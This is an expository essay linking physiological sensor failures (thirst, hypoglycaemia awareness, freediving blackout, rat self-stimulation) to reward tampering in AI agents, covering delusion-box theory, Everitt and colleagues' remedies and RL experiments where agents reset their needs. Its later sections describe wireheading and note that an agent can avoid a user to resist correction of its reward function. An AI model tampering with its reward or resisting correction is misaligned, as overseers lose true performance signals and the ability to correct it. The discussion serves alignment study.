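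Compulsive water drinking is harder to classify. Some people, many of them with schizophrenia, drink many litres a day even when their blood is already dilute. A few may have a low thirst threshold, and medication that dries the mouth can add a misleading cue. Others drink because of delusions or habit. Limiting water intake can prevent a dangerous fall in blood sodium, but correcting the thirst signal would help only those whose signal is wrong.

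### Warnings that fade with use

If a person with type 1 diabetes injects more insulin than they need, their blood sugar can fall too low. Normally this releases adrenaline, which causes trembling, sweating and a pounding heart, and these symptoms prompt the person to eat some sugar. After repeated lows, the symptoms begin only at a lower glucose level. The brain may then run short of glucose before they appear, leaving the person too confused to treat the problem.

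About a quarter of people with type 1 diabetes have reduced awareness of low blood sugar. *Severe Hypoglycemia* reports that severe lows are six times as common among them. Each unnoticed low can weaken the warning symptoms of the next.

Repeated low blood sugar has the same effect in people without diabetes. *High intensity interval training as a novel treatment for impaired awareness* proposes that the response fades through habituation, much as rats respond less to a flavour they have tasted repeatedly.

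Avoiding lows partly reverses the change. *The impact of technology on impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia* describes three studies from the 1990s:

- Fanelli and colleagues had people avoid lows for three months. Their symptoms became stronger, their adrenaline response recovered, and the improvement lasted a year. But the response of glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, increased by only about 20%, and people who had had diabetes for over 15 years improved very little.
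- Cranston and colleagues found that both symptoms and adrenaline responses improved after at least three weeks without a reading below 3.5 mmol/l.
- Dagogo-Jack and colleagues found that symptoms improved after three months, but adrenaline responses did not.

The third result suggests that people can feel the warning again without releasing more adrenaline, perhaps because they have become more sensitive to it. They might then notice low blood sugar in time to eat, but still lack part of the hormonal defence that would raise it automatically.

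A continuous glucose monitor can replace the missing warning, but it may not help someone who no longer treats its readings as urgent. *The consequences of hypoglycaemia* cites a clinic study in which a third of people at high risk of severe lows expressed little concern about them.

### Running out of oxygen without an urge to breathe

Breath-holding is the simplest example outside feeding, because a person can create the false signal within a minute. The urge to breathe depends much more on rising carbon dioxide than on falling oxygen. This usually works well because the body produces carbon dioxide as it uses oxygen.

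Breathing fast and deeply before a dive makes carbon dioxide an unreliable signal of how much oxygen the diver has. It removes a lot of carbon dioxide but adds little oxygen, because blood leaving the lungs already carries almost as much oxygen as it can. *Toward a hyperventilation detection system in freediving* explains that the urge to breathe then comes later, so the diver holds their breath for longer while oxygen continues to fall.

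A simplified example shows how the urge to breathe can come too late. Suppose the urge begins when carbon dioxide reaches a pressure of 50 mmHg, and a breath-hold raises carbon dioxide by 5 mmHg a minute while lowering oxygen by 25. A diver who starts with carbon dioxide at 40 and oxygen at 105 feels the urge after two minutes, with oxygen at 55. Overbreathing might change the starting values to 25 and 120. The urge would then come after five minutes, but oxygen would fall to 27 after about 3.7 minutes. *Effects of hyperventilation on repeated breath-holding while in a fasting state* gives roughly that level as the theoretical limit of consciousness. Overbreathing would delay the fall to that level by only 36 seconds, but it would delay the urge to breathe by three minutes.

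The oxygen level at which divers black out varies. *Hypoxic blackout in dynamic apnea* notes that some trained divers have stayed conscious with blood oxygen saturation well below 50%, the level near which people often assume blackout occurs. Divers can also ignore the urge to breathe, so a blackout doesn't prove that the urge was absent. *The physiology of survival* points out that exercise makes oxygen fall so steeply that even a swimmer who feels the urge may have very little time to act.

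Coming up from depth creates another danger. The pressure at 10 metres is about twice that at the surface, so oxygen in the lungs at 50 mmHg would fall to about 25 mmHg during the ascent, even if the diver used none. A diver can therefore feel fine at the bottom and black out just before surfacing.

*Effects of hyperventilation on oxygenation, apnea breaking points, diving response* cites 175 breath-hold diving deaths in Australia between 2001 and 2013, of which investigators linked 22 to blackout from low oxygen. The true number is probably higher, because blackout is hard to establish after a drowning. Not all of these divers had hyperventilated, but in those who did, hyperventilation made the urge to breathe a less reliable warning of low oxygen.

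### Obesity and anorexia are not simple sensor faults

Most people with obesity have high leptin, which correctly reflects their large fat stores, so most obesity is not a milder form of leptin deficiency. Hinney, Körner and Fischer-Posovszky explain that common obesity involves many gene variants with small effects, which interact with a person's environment, while disorders caused by a single gene are rare. Wabitsch and colleagues tested another 290 severely obese children who had detectable leptin and found no leptin mutations.

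Leptin resistance may still contribute to common obesity, but mice can become obese on a rich diet before they develop it. The success of GLP-1 drugs doesn't show that a signal was missing, because a strong enough satiety signal can reduce eating even in someone whose own signals are accurate.

Anorexia nervosa fits this pattern even less well. Farooqi and colleagues note that leptin is greatly reduced in people with the disorder, as expected when someone has little fat. If a false leptin signal were stopping them from eating, their leptin would be high. Their brains may respond abnormally to hunger, but the signal correctly indicates that they are short of energy.

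## Animals given direct control of the signal

A diver can change one bodily signal for a few minutes by overbreathing. Experimenters have given rats and mice much more direct control by connecting a lever to the brain. Pressing it changes neural activity without changing the rest of the body. Some hungry rats starve themselves for stimulation of the brain's reward pathways. Mice press a lever to switch off artificially induced thirst, but these experiments did not test whether a dehydrated mouse would choose this relief over water.

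### A misplaced electrode

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds tried to put an electrode into a rat's midbrain, but the tip ended up well forward of its target, as Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Olds put the rat on a table top and switched on the current whenever it entered a particular corner. The rat kept going back there, and when Olds chose a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one instead. Olds and Peter Milner then let other rats press a bar to stimulate their own brains, and published the results in 1954.

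Some earlier researchers had stimulated the same areas without noticing that animals would work for the stimulation. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs tested more than 400 sites in cats' brains and found three that made the cats purr, all in the posterior lateral hypothalamus. Olds later found that rats pressed fastest, and for the weakest current, when the current was delivered to the same area.

Olds thought that self-stimulation contradicted Hull's drive-reduction theory, because the rats worked to increase activity in their brains and no need was being reduced. But the current might have reduced a drive by imitating the signal that normally follows a meal.

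### Rats that gave up food and water

In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats a limited time each day to press a bar for food, then added a second bar that stimulated the brain. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation, neglected the food and starved.

In the same year, Spies reported that rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus chose stimulation over food even after long deprivation, while rats with electrodes elsewhere did not. He suggested that the current switched on the mechanism that signals food intake. If so, the starving rats passed up food because they felt fed, and pressing the lever was a form of sensor tampering.

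In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) gave 16 rats water only when they pressed a lever during a daily 30-minute session. For four days, a second lever on the opposite wall gave a 0.3-second burst of brain stimulation. Eight rats cut their pressing for water by more than half on each of those days. When the researchers repeated the experiment with food, the same eight rats gave up food, and the other eight kept working for it.

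Rossi and Stutz recorded the timing of every burst of stimulation that each rat gave itself. Later they switched off the stimulation lever and played the same pattern back into the rat's brain while it pressed for food or water. A false signal of fullness should have reduced this pressing whether or not the rat controlled the current, but pressing did not fall significantly. The stimulation also never made the rats eat or drink, so it showed no sign of affecting hunger or thirst. Rossi and Stutz concluded that the rats starved because they preferred the stimulation. On this evidence, self-stimulation is closer to wireheading than to sensor tampering.

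Seven of the eight rats that deprived themselves had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of fibres that runs through the lateral hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. None of the other rats had an electrode in either place. The rats that deprived themselves had also pressed faster for stimulation before the choice began, so they may simply have had a stronger reward. Rossi and Stutz could not separate the effect of electrode position from that of reward strength without finding another site that rats would press for equally hard.

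These experiments also made starvation unusually likely. The researchers set each rat's current to produce the fastest pressing, and the rats had only half an hour a day to eat. An animal with food available all day could spend hours at the stimulation lever and still eat enough. Rats also don't always choose stimulation, and in other choice tests they have clearly preferred sugar pellets.

### Hunger can make stimulation more rewarding

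Rats seem to compare stimulation with natural rewards on a common scale. Kent Conover and Peter Shizgal showed in the 1990s that rats prefer sufficiently strong stimulation to a sugar solution, and value the two together more than stimulation alone.

Hunger often raises the value of stimulation as well as that of food, so it may not tip this comparison towards food as the rat starves. According to *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that ate when the researchers stimulated its lateral hypothalamus also stimulated itself at a high rate, and food deprivation often increased that rate considerably. In *Runway performance of rats for brain-stimulation or food reward*, hungry rats ran faster towards stimulation, and thirst had a smaller effect. Their speed changed abruptly when the researchers changed how hungry they were, but gradually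 when the reward changed. Hunger therefore seems to affect the rat's motivation directly, without new learning.

Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, recorded from monkey neurons that responded to food when the animals were hungry but not when they were full. Monkeys also stimulated themselves in the region of these neurons, and did so less when full. Electrical stimulation at some sites may therefore imitate the sight or taste of food.

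That would make self-stimulation resemble sham feeding. In the homeostatic learning model with squared drive, a press that imitates 1 unit of food gives a reward of 19 at a deficit of 10 and 39 at a deficit of 20. Real food worth 1 unit gives the same rewards, so growing hunger does not turn the rat back to food. At a site where stimulation gives a fixed reward of 30, the rat should switch to food once its deficit passes 15.5. The model therefore predicts that rats will starve more readily at sites where hunger strengthens self-stimulation. Researchers could test this by measuring the effect of hunger at each site before offering the choice, with the currents set so that the rats press equally hard when well fed.

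### Silencing hunger neurons

Neurons that signal hunger or thirst resemble a bodily sensor more closely than the medial forebrain bundle does. Betley and colleagues silenced AgRP neurons, which signal hunger, while mice tasted a flavour or stayed in a particular place, and the mice came to prefer that flavour or place. Silencing these neurons does not feed a mouse, so the mice learned these preferences without any improvement in their bodily state.

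A place preference requires little effort, though, and mice did not learn to press a lever to turn AgRP neurons off. Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues (2017) note in *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement* that mice have even worked to turn these neurons on. This is hard to explain if a hungry mouse eats mainly to escape the unpleasantness of AgRP activity.

AgRP activity has after-effects that make food more attractive, which may explain part of the conflict. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, a single trial in which a food followed AgRP stimulation made mice overeat that food later. The learned appetite was specific to that food, since letting the mice eat their fill of it removed the effect. A mouse that presses a lever to turn the neurons on might be learning from this after-effect, but if no food follows,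 it is unclear what besides the lever would gain value.

A preference for a place could also partly reflect better memory of it. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* reports that briefly inhibiting these neurons helps mice learn about the place they are in. Better memory is unlikely to be the full explanation, since a mouse that remembers a place better would not necessarily like it more. But because memory may contribute, the strength of a preference is an uncertain measure of how rewarding the inhibition was.

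### Working to stop artificial thirst

The evidence for thirst is stronger because mice will work to reduce the signal. William Allen and colleagues trained mice to press a lever that gave no water but paused the artificial activation of their thirst neurons for 20 seconds (Medical Xpress, 2017). The researchers had genetically labelled cells in the median preoptic nucleus that become active after 48 hours without water, and they stimulated these cells continuously with light between pauses.

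Five mice learned to press for the stimulation over several half-hour sessions, and they kept pressing until the end of each session. They pressed more when the stimulation was stronger. Five other mice, in which the researchers had labelled cells active in normal, well-watered conditions, did not learn to press, so the light alone can't explain the result.

Leib and colleagues tested thirst neurons in three connected brain structures. They stimulated the neurons with light continuously through the night and gave each mouse two levers, one that paused the light for ten seconds and one that did nothing. The mice preferred the working lever, so a general increase in activity does not explain their pressing. Control mice, whose cells made a fluorescent protein but did not respond to light, pressed little or not at all.

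If the average press counts are for a single 12-hour night, they put an upper limit on how much stimulation the mice avoided:

| Thirst neurons stimulated | Average presses | Longest possible total pause | Share of the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median preoptic nucleus | 850 | 2 hours 22 minutes | 20% |
| Subfornical organ | 169 | 28 minutes | 4% |
| Organum vasculosum | 134 | 22 minutes | 3% |

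The mice clearly learned what the lever did, but even the group that pressed it most endured the stimulation for most of the night. The artificial thirst may have been mild, since the light flashed only five times a second in this test, and mice also have to sleep. The higher count for the median preoptic nucleus fits its position in the circuit, where it receives signals from the other two structures.

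Leib and colleagues then stimulated the fibres that run from the median preoptic nucleus to three other parts of the brain. Stimulating any of the three pathways made mice drink. Mice avoided a chamber where either of two pathways was stimulated, but not one where the third, which runs to the paraventricular thalamus, was stimulated. They did not press a lever to stop stimulation of any of the three. A signal can therefore make an animal drink without being unpleasant, and an animal may avoid an unpleasant signal but not work to stop it. The researchers suggest that each pathway may carry only part of the unpleasantness. The same explanation might apply to AgRP neurons, whose activity mice avoid but do not work to silence.

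The natural activity of thirst neurons supports the idea that mice learn from the same kind of change when they drink. In Allen's experiment, activity in the labelled cells fell within about a minute when thirsty mice drank freely. It fell over many minutes when the mice had to press a lever for each drop, and did not fall when the lever stopped delivering water. A mouse pressing for water would therefore get a little relief from each drop.

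### Relief or water?

These experiments do not include the choice that made self-stimulation so striking. The researchers induced the thirst, and pressing the lever removed it. In a mouse that has drunk enough, pressing the lever corrects a false thirst signal, bringing the sensed state closer to the true one. Tampering would require a dehydrated mouse to turn off an accurate thirst signal.

A direct test would give dehydrated mice one lever that delivers water and another that silences their thirst neurons. Thirsty mice almost stopped drinking when Zimmerman and colleagues silenced these neurons, so a mouse that learned to keep them silent might not drink until something else made it stop pressing the second lever.

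The mouse might also choose water, for two reasons. Drinking releases dopamine, while quieting thirst neurons alone does not, so water may be the stronger reward. A drink also keeps the neurons quiet for much longer than a press that silences them for a few seconds. The outcome might therefore depend on how long each press silences the neurons, and an experiment should vary that duration.

### Cocaine as a change in a regulated signal

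Allen told Medical Xpress that animals may drink to "feel less bad", and suggested that similar mechanisms could operate in drug addiction. In 2017, Keramati, Gutkin and colleagues proposed a detailed version of this idea, in which cocaine is rewarding because it quickly moves an internal variable towards its setpoint, but long-term use slowly raises the setpoint. When the drug wears off, the user is further from the setpoint than before.

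Drug use would escalate if the setpoint rose. Suppose the variable is at 0 without the drug, each dose adds 1, and a quarter of the total clears every five minutes. With a setpoint of 4, a rat would take about four doses quickly and then one every five minutes to stay near it. With a setpoint of 8, it would take about eight doses quickly and then two every five minutes. By the same calculation, a rat would press less often if each dose were larger, as rats in cocaine experiments usually do.

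The 2017 simulations reproduced the escalation seen in rats with long daily access to cocaine, as well as relapse after a single dose. Keramati and colleagues also reported new experiments in rats that agreed with the model's predictions. This is better support than a fit to old data alone, but the regulated variable is still hypothetical. The objection that the distance from a setpoint is a "convenient fiction" is stronger here than for hunger and thirst, because the body's actual energy and water levels can be measured, whereas the evidence for a raised cocaine setpoint comes largely from the increased drug use it is meant to explain.

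Relief may also be the wrong explanation for some drug use. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) points out that people with addictions often pursue a drug strongly while reporting that they place little value on it. If each dose corrected a large deficit, we would expect them to value it highly. The paper instead attributes the mismatch to drugs hijacking the dopamine circuits, so that habits overpower deliberate decisions. Relief and hijacking could both operate in the same person. They are hard to separate for cocaine, which blocks the removal of dopamine and so may change both the regulated variable and the reward signal.

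### Learning what a lever does

A mouse can learn to press a lever for relief without knowing that it has thirst neurons or that their activity can differ from the state of its blood. It only has to press once, feel better and become more likely to press again. In all of these experiments, the researchers had already connected the lever to the brain, and the animals learned its effect by trying it. This kind of learning is enough to produce dangerous behaviour, as the starving rats showed, but it is not evidence that an animal would look for a way to alter a sensor.

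To show planning, an animal would have to choose the lever before pressing it had ever brought relief. Researchers could first teach a mouse, while it was not thirsty, that a lever turned on a tone. Later, with the lever absent, they could make the mouse thirsty and play the tone each time they silenced its thirst neurons. If the mouse pressed the lever as soon as they returned it, it would have combined the two facts to predict that pressing would bring relief. Even then, it might expect the lever to quench its thirst just as water does, without knowing that its body would still need water.

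## Why an agent rewarded on sensed need can gain by altering the sensor

A mouse has to press a lever before it can learn that pressing brings relief. An agent that plans ahead doesn't need to try the lever first if its model of the world already predicts how the lever affects its sensor. If its reward depends only on the sensor's reading, the agent will alter the reading whenever that is easier than meeting the need.

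Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a general form of the problem. The agent cannot see the state of the world $s$ directly. It receives an observation $o$ and a reward $\tilde R(o)$ that depends only on the observation, although the designer wanted to reward something about the state. Most actions change the observation only by changing the state, as eating lowers a hunger reading because food enters the body, but a tampering action changes the observation directly.

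Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, tampering is always available and always gives a reward of 1, and honest actions never give more than some $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1. Africa and Ting prove that the agent will then tamper, whatever its discount factor $\gamma$. Tampering at every step gives a total discounted reward of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible. An honest step gives at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ less reward than tampering, and the agent cannot recover this loss later because tampering would already give the maximum reward at every later step.

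Homeostatic reward does not meet these conditions. It rewards a fall in drive, so a second reset straight after the first brings no reward. An agent that tampers instead of eating may also die and lose the chance to tamper again. Whether tampering increases total reward therefore depends on what the agent gives up to do it and on what happens to the body.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a hypothetical agent with complete control over its own senses. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent and runs any program the agent gives it. At first it passes every observation through unchanged. The agent is an idealised learner with unlimited computing power, modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal reward-seeking agent.

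A reward-seeking agent would program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be its confidence that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than $p$ per step, and not using it is worth less than $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest behaviour earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches to altering the sensor by the time it is two-thirds sure that this will work. If the average is 0.9, it may not switch until it is about 91% sure, but exploring can provide the extra evidence.

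Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. A goal-seeking agent would use it to fake the observations that signal success, if this were quicker than succeeding. A prediction-seeking agent would use it to feed itself observations that are easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau support these claims with arguments rather than full proofs.

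*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a simulated agent that searched a grid for a tile that dispensed rewards. Another tile let the agent modify its sensors so that every observation carried the largest reward the software could handle, about $10^{16}$. The agent planned six steps ahead, so it searched normally until the second tile came within that range, then headed straight for it. Afterwards every action gave the same reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

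The reward-seeking agent with a delusion box might still protect itself, unlike the self-stimulating rats, which neglected themselves. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that could alter the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent that seeks only to survive, because the box gives it a reward of 1 at every step as long as its code stays intact. It can also fake the reward without changing its other observations, so it can still detect danger.

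### Starving with a satisfied sensor

Homeostatic reward provides no such stream of reward to protect. In a simple example, an agent's need rises by 1 at every step. Before the step ends, the agent must either eat, which removes the need, or reset its sensor, which clears only the reading. Its reward is the fall in squared sensed need, minus 2 for eating or 0.5 for resetting. After ten steps without food, the body dies and all rewards stop. The discount factor is 0.9.

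Both actions return the reading to zero by the end of the step, so only their costs matter. Eating forever costs $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. Resetting the sensor until death costs

$$0.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{10}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 3.3$$

so the agent prefers to starve. Death even makes this plan more attractive, since resetting the sensor forever would cost 5.

The designer could add a penalty for dying, but it arrives ten steps later, so the agent counts only about 35% of it. The penalty must therefore exceed $(20 - 3.26)/0.349 \approx 48$ before eating at every step becomes better than tampering until death.

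But the agent's third option is to reset the sensor nine times and eat on the tenth step, which keeps the body alive and loses 5.9 in total reward. This is better than starving once the penalty passes about 7.6, and raising the penalty further has no effect. A reward of 0.76 for each step alive would have the same effect as the penalty. Either measure keeps the agent alive but close to starvation.

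A second sensor that the agent cannot reset works better. Suppose the drive is the sum of the two squared readings, and the second sensor always shows the true need. Over ten steps without food, the second reading climbs from 0 to 10, giving rewards of −1, −3, −5 and so on to −19. After discounting, these rewards add up to −54, so the total for tampering until death is now about −57.

| Behaviour | Total with one sensor | Total with a second sensor |
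|---|---|---|
| Eat at every step | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| Reset until death | −3.3 | −57.3 |
| Reset nine times, then eat, and repeat | −5.9 | −29.3 |
| Reset twice, then eat, and repeat | −9.5 | −11.2 |

These totals include no death penalty. With the second sensor, the agent does best by eating every third step and still resetting the first sensor in between, but it can no longer hide its need for long. This protection would disappear if one action could alter both sensors, just as one fault can distort several satiety signals.

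### A cap on reward from sensed changes

Resetting a need sensor can make an agent neglect its body, but it cannot produce unlimited reward. The rewards cancel for a drive $D_t$ that the agent calculates from its sensors, just as they do for the true drive. Without discounting, the rewards over $T$ steps add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

Drive is never negative, so this total cannot exceed $D_0$. Discounting does not raise the limit, because each intermediate drive is subtracted first and added back later with slightly less weight. Resetting the sensor does not raise it either, because a reset only sets the next drive to zero. In the survival example the starting drive was zero, so neither eating nor tampering could earn a positive total, and the agent looked for the way to keep the reading low that lost the least reward.

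*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) proves this bound for an agent that can press a button to reset its needs and also earns up to 1 for completing a task. The agent's drive starts at 0.75, so if it fails the task, it cannot earn more than 0.75 however often it presses the button. Metoyer then checked 200 layouts of each of two maze tasks, and every layout had a route by which an agent could complete the task and earn more than 0.75. On the best routes that used the button, the agent pressed it once or twice. An ideal agent would therefore tamper a little and still complete the task, although the agents Metoyer trained mostly failed.

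Sham feeding has no such cap, because the agent gets reward for a predicted drop in drive that never happens. In this model, the agent can therefore get far more reward from a false taste than from resetting its sensor.

The cap also disappears if the designer rewards relief but does not penalize rising need. In the survival example, each reset would then earn a reward of 1 before deductions, and an agent that never died could collect a total of 10 from a starting drive of zero.

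Changing the setpoint can also let an agent exceed the cap on total reward. If the setpoint is 10 and drive is the squared distance from it, moving from 0 to 10 earns 100. If the agent could then switch its setpoint to 0 without losing reward, moving back would earn another 100, and it could repeat the cycle forever.

### Changing the rule or changing its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two kinds of tampering. Reward function tampering changes the rule that turns information into reward, as when a homeostatic agent moves its setpoint. Input tampering changes the information that the rule receives, as when the agent resets its need sensor. A remedy for one kind may not work for the other.

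The designer can prevent function tampering by making the agent judge all future outcomes with its present reward function. An agent with an energy of 4 and a setpoint of 10 then gains nothing by lowering the setpoint to 4, because it would still be 6 units short under its present reward function.

This remedy can make an agent resist correction. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user would correct the function. An agent that foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its function will never change has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. This second agent is easier to correct, but it also has no reason to protect its function from accidents.

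Both versions assume that the reward function scores only the state of the world, not the function itself, and that changing the function does not directly affect the world. The second assumption fails if, for example, other agents can read the function and respond to it.

Another remedy for function tampering is to have the agent learn the intended reward from a user, while preventing its actions from biasing what it expects to learn. The designer must then specify how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants, including when the agent has corrupted that feedback.

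Judging outcomes by the present reward function does not prevent input tampering, because that function still computes reward from the false reading. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the function the whole record of the agent's actions and observations, so that the reward can depend on whether a sensor was reset. They show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of behaving reliably does the task, since the function could reward only that behaviour. But a designer who knew that behaviour in such detail could usually program it directly.

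*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a different remedy for false rewards, in which the agent treats each reward as evidence about what it should value. This alone does not stop tampering. Suppose a chess program assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 and a one-third probability to it being worth +1, while an undecided game is worth 0. If the program loses and rigs its reward to read +1, it will conclude from the reading that losing was good.

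Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action only if the agent expects each reward to follow it as often as the agent's beliefs about value imply. The chess program should expect a reward of +1 for losing only a third of the time, so it may not rig the reading to show +1 every time. Without the rigging, losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the program tries to avoid losing.

This test works only if the agent's predictions of reward agree with its beliefs about value whenever its sensors are intact. Designers might ensure this by calibrating the agent in a few situations where they know the sensors are intact. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. To apply to bodily regulation, it must be extended to long sequences, because each meal changes the value of the next.

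### Valuing the body instead of the reading

The most direct remedy for input tampering is to reward the agent for the true state as its model represents it. Hibbard (2011) proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* as an answer to the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then assigns value to the states in that model. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares how they are doing.

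Such an agent would have no reason to reset its sensor in the survival example. Its model would include the reset, so the agent would attribute the lower reading to the reset and leave its estimate of its need unchanged. It would lose 0.5 by resetting and gain nothing. Everitt and Hutter prove a simple version of this argument, in which value depends only on the part of the world outside the sensor, so the sensor's condition does not affect it. They also warn that the sensor's reading is itself part of the state of the world, so a carelessly defined value could still reward the agent for changing the reading.

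The designer must define this value before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions that it later matches to parts of the model, but the agent fails if nothing matches. He supports the proposal with two worked examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. Stored energy and body water should be easier to specify than most goals, since a designer can measure them independently and check that the agent has found the right quantities.

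The agent still has to infer its true state from sensors. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts that such a mental model comes from observations. If a hunger sensor breaks and always reads zero, an agent that values its stored energy may believe it is well fed and starve, even though it has no wish to deceive itself. People who have lost their sense of thirst are in a similar position, however much they want to stay healthy.

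According to *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair defence of Hibbard's remedy, which is meant to remove the motive to tamper, not to guarantee accurate beliefs. But errors about bodily need can be harder to notice than this one, because the agent may get no sign of them until it is close to death.

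Everitt and colleagues explain that to avoid such errors, an agent that learns its model by predicting observations needs some possible future observation that would reveal its true state. Without one, better predictions do not require the model to track that state. "I am full" and "my sensor is stuck at full" predict the same hunger readings, so the agent needs other evidence, such as its weight or strength, to tell them apart. The second sensor in the survival example therefore helps an agent that values its true state find out what that state is, and it also discourages tampering by an agent that values readings.

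The same issue arises in active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about the observations they prefer. If an agent prefers a reading that shows it is fed, it can get that reading by eating or by altering the sensor. The theory also gives agents a reason to seek informative observations, which a sensor fixed at one value can't provide. But a strong enough preference for the reading could outweigh that reason. Defining the agent's preferences over its bodily state instead would remove the motive to tamper, but the agent would still have to infer that state from its sensors.

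## Experiments with artificial agents that can reset their own needs

An agent rewarded on its sensor's reading can gain by tampering with the sensor, but only if one of its actions allows this. Most artificial agents that learn from homeostatic reward have no such action. They get correct readings of simulated variables, so their success at keeping those variables stable is weak evidence of whether they would tamper if they could.

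*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated agent that searches a room for resources at fixed places. It can walk, run, turn, consume and sleep. The agent must learn how its body responds to these actions, but it always receives the exact distance of each internal variable from its setpoint. With training, it learned where to find the resource it lacked. The paper describes no action that changes the agent's reading of an internal variable without changing its body.

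In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024), a simulated four-legged animal had to balance two nutrients, whose levels it sensed correctly. Red balls supplied one nutrient and blue balls the other, and the animal died if either level went too far above or below its setpoint.

Yoshida and colleagues' test phase came close to offering a sham food. They switched off learning and gave every ball the same mixture of nutrients, so colour no longer showed what a ball contained. When the mixture was mostly red nutrient, the animals took in more of it than expected. The researchers suggest that animals short of the blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do, even though they already had too much of the red nutrient. But the animals had no better food to choose and could not learn from the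 mistake, so the test doesn't show whether they would have kept preferring a misleading food.

A 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues describes homeostatic agents that learn from camera images and control real robots, but it does not discuss agents that alter their own sensors.

### Three needs and a reset action

Metoyer's agents, some of which could reset their needs, moved around small simulated rooms and could see only part of a room at a time. In DoorKey, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it had 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Completing either task earned a reward of up to 1, with slower agents earning less.

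The agents also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slightly at every step. A new view reduced the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door reduced the matching need to zero. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. The agents received homeostatic reward in addition to the task reward.

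One of the agents' seven actions normally did nothing. In some runs, Metoyer made this action set all three needs to zero. The agents trained for two million steps per run with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent completed the task at least 90% of the time near the end of training.

| Task | Growth of each need per step | Rescaling | Runs solved without the reset | Runs solved with the reset |
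|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Rescaling is a PPO option that adjusts the learning signal in each small batch of experience to a standard size. Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it.

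### Satisfied for no good reason

The DoorKey agents that could reset their own needs usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes. They kept their needs low, with an average drive of 0.018 to 0.043.

This was a poor way to earn reward. The agents' total discounted reward was about 0.69 to 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.75 for any agent that fails the task. The best routes that completed the task earned at least 1.46 on the same layouts. Metoyer calculated the ideal behaviour in a smaller version of DoorKey, where tampering added only 0.012 to the total at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one.

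The trained agents still chose their actions almost at random. The typical DoorKey agent with the reset scored between 1.84 and 1.94 on a measure of randomness whose maximum is 1.946. An agent choosing at random would use the reset on 14% of steps. At the slower growth rate, the trained agents used it on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on rescaling, and at the faster rate, on 27% or 19%.

Metoyer suggests that nearly random behaviour was already satisfying enough to hide the value of the task. Metoyer did not test a fully random agent, but we can estimate its reward. If we ignore any relief from keys, doors and new views, an agent that used the reset at random would earn about 0.69 when needs grew at the slower rate. The trained agents earned 0.69 to 0.71, so training had barely increased their reward. At the faster rate, a random agent would earn about 0.55, while the trained agents earned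 0.70 to 0.72. They had learned to reset more often when their needs grew faster, but not to open the door and reach the goal.

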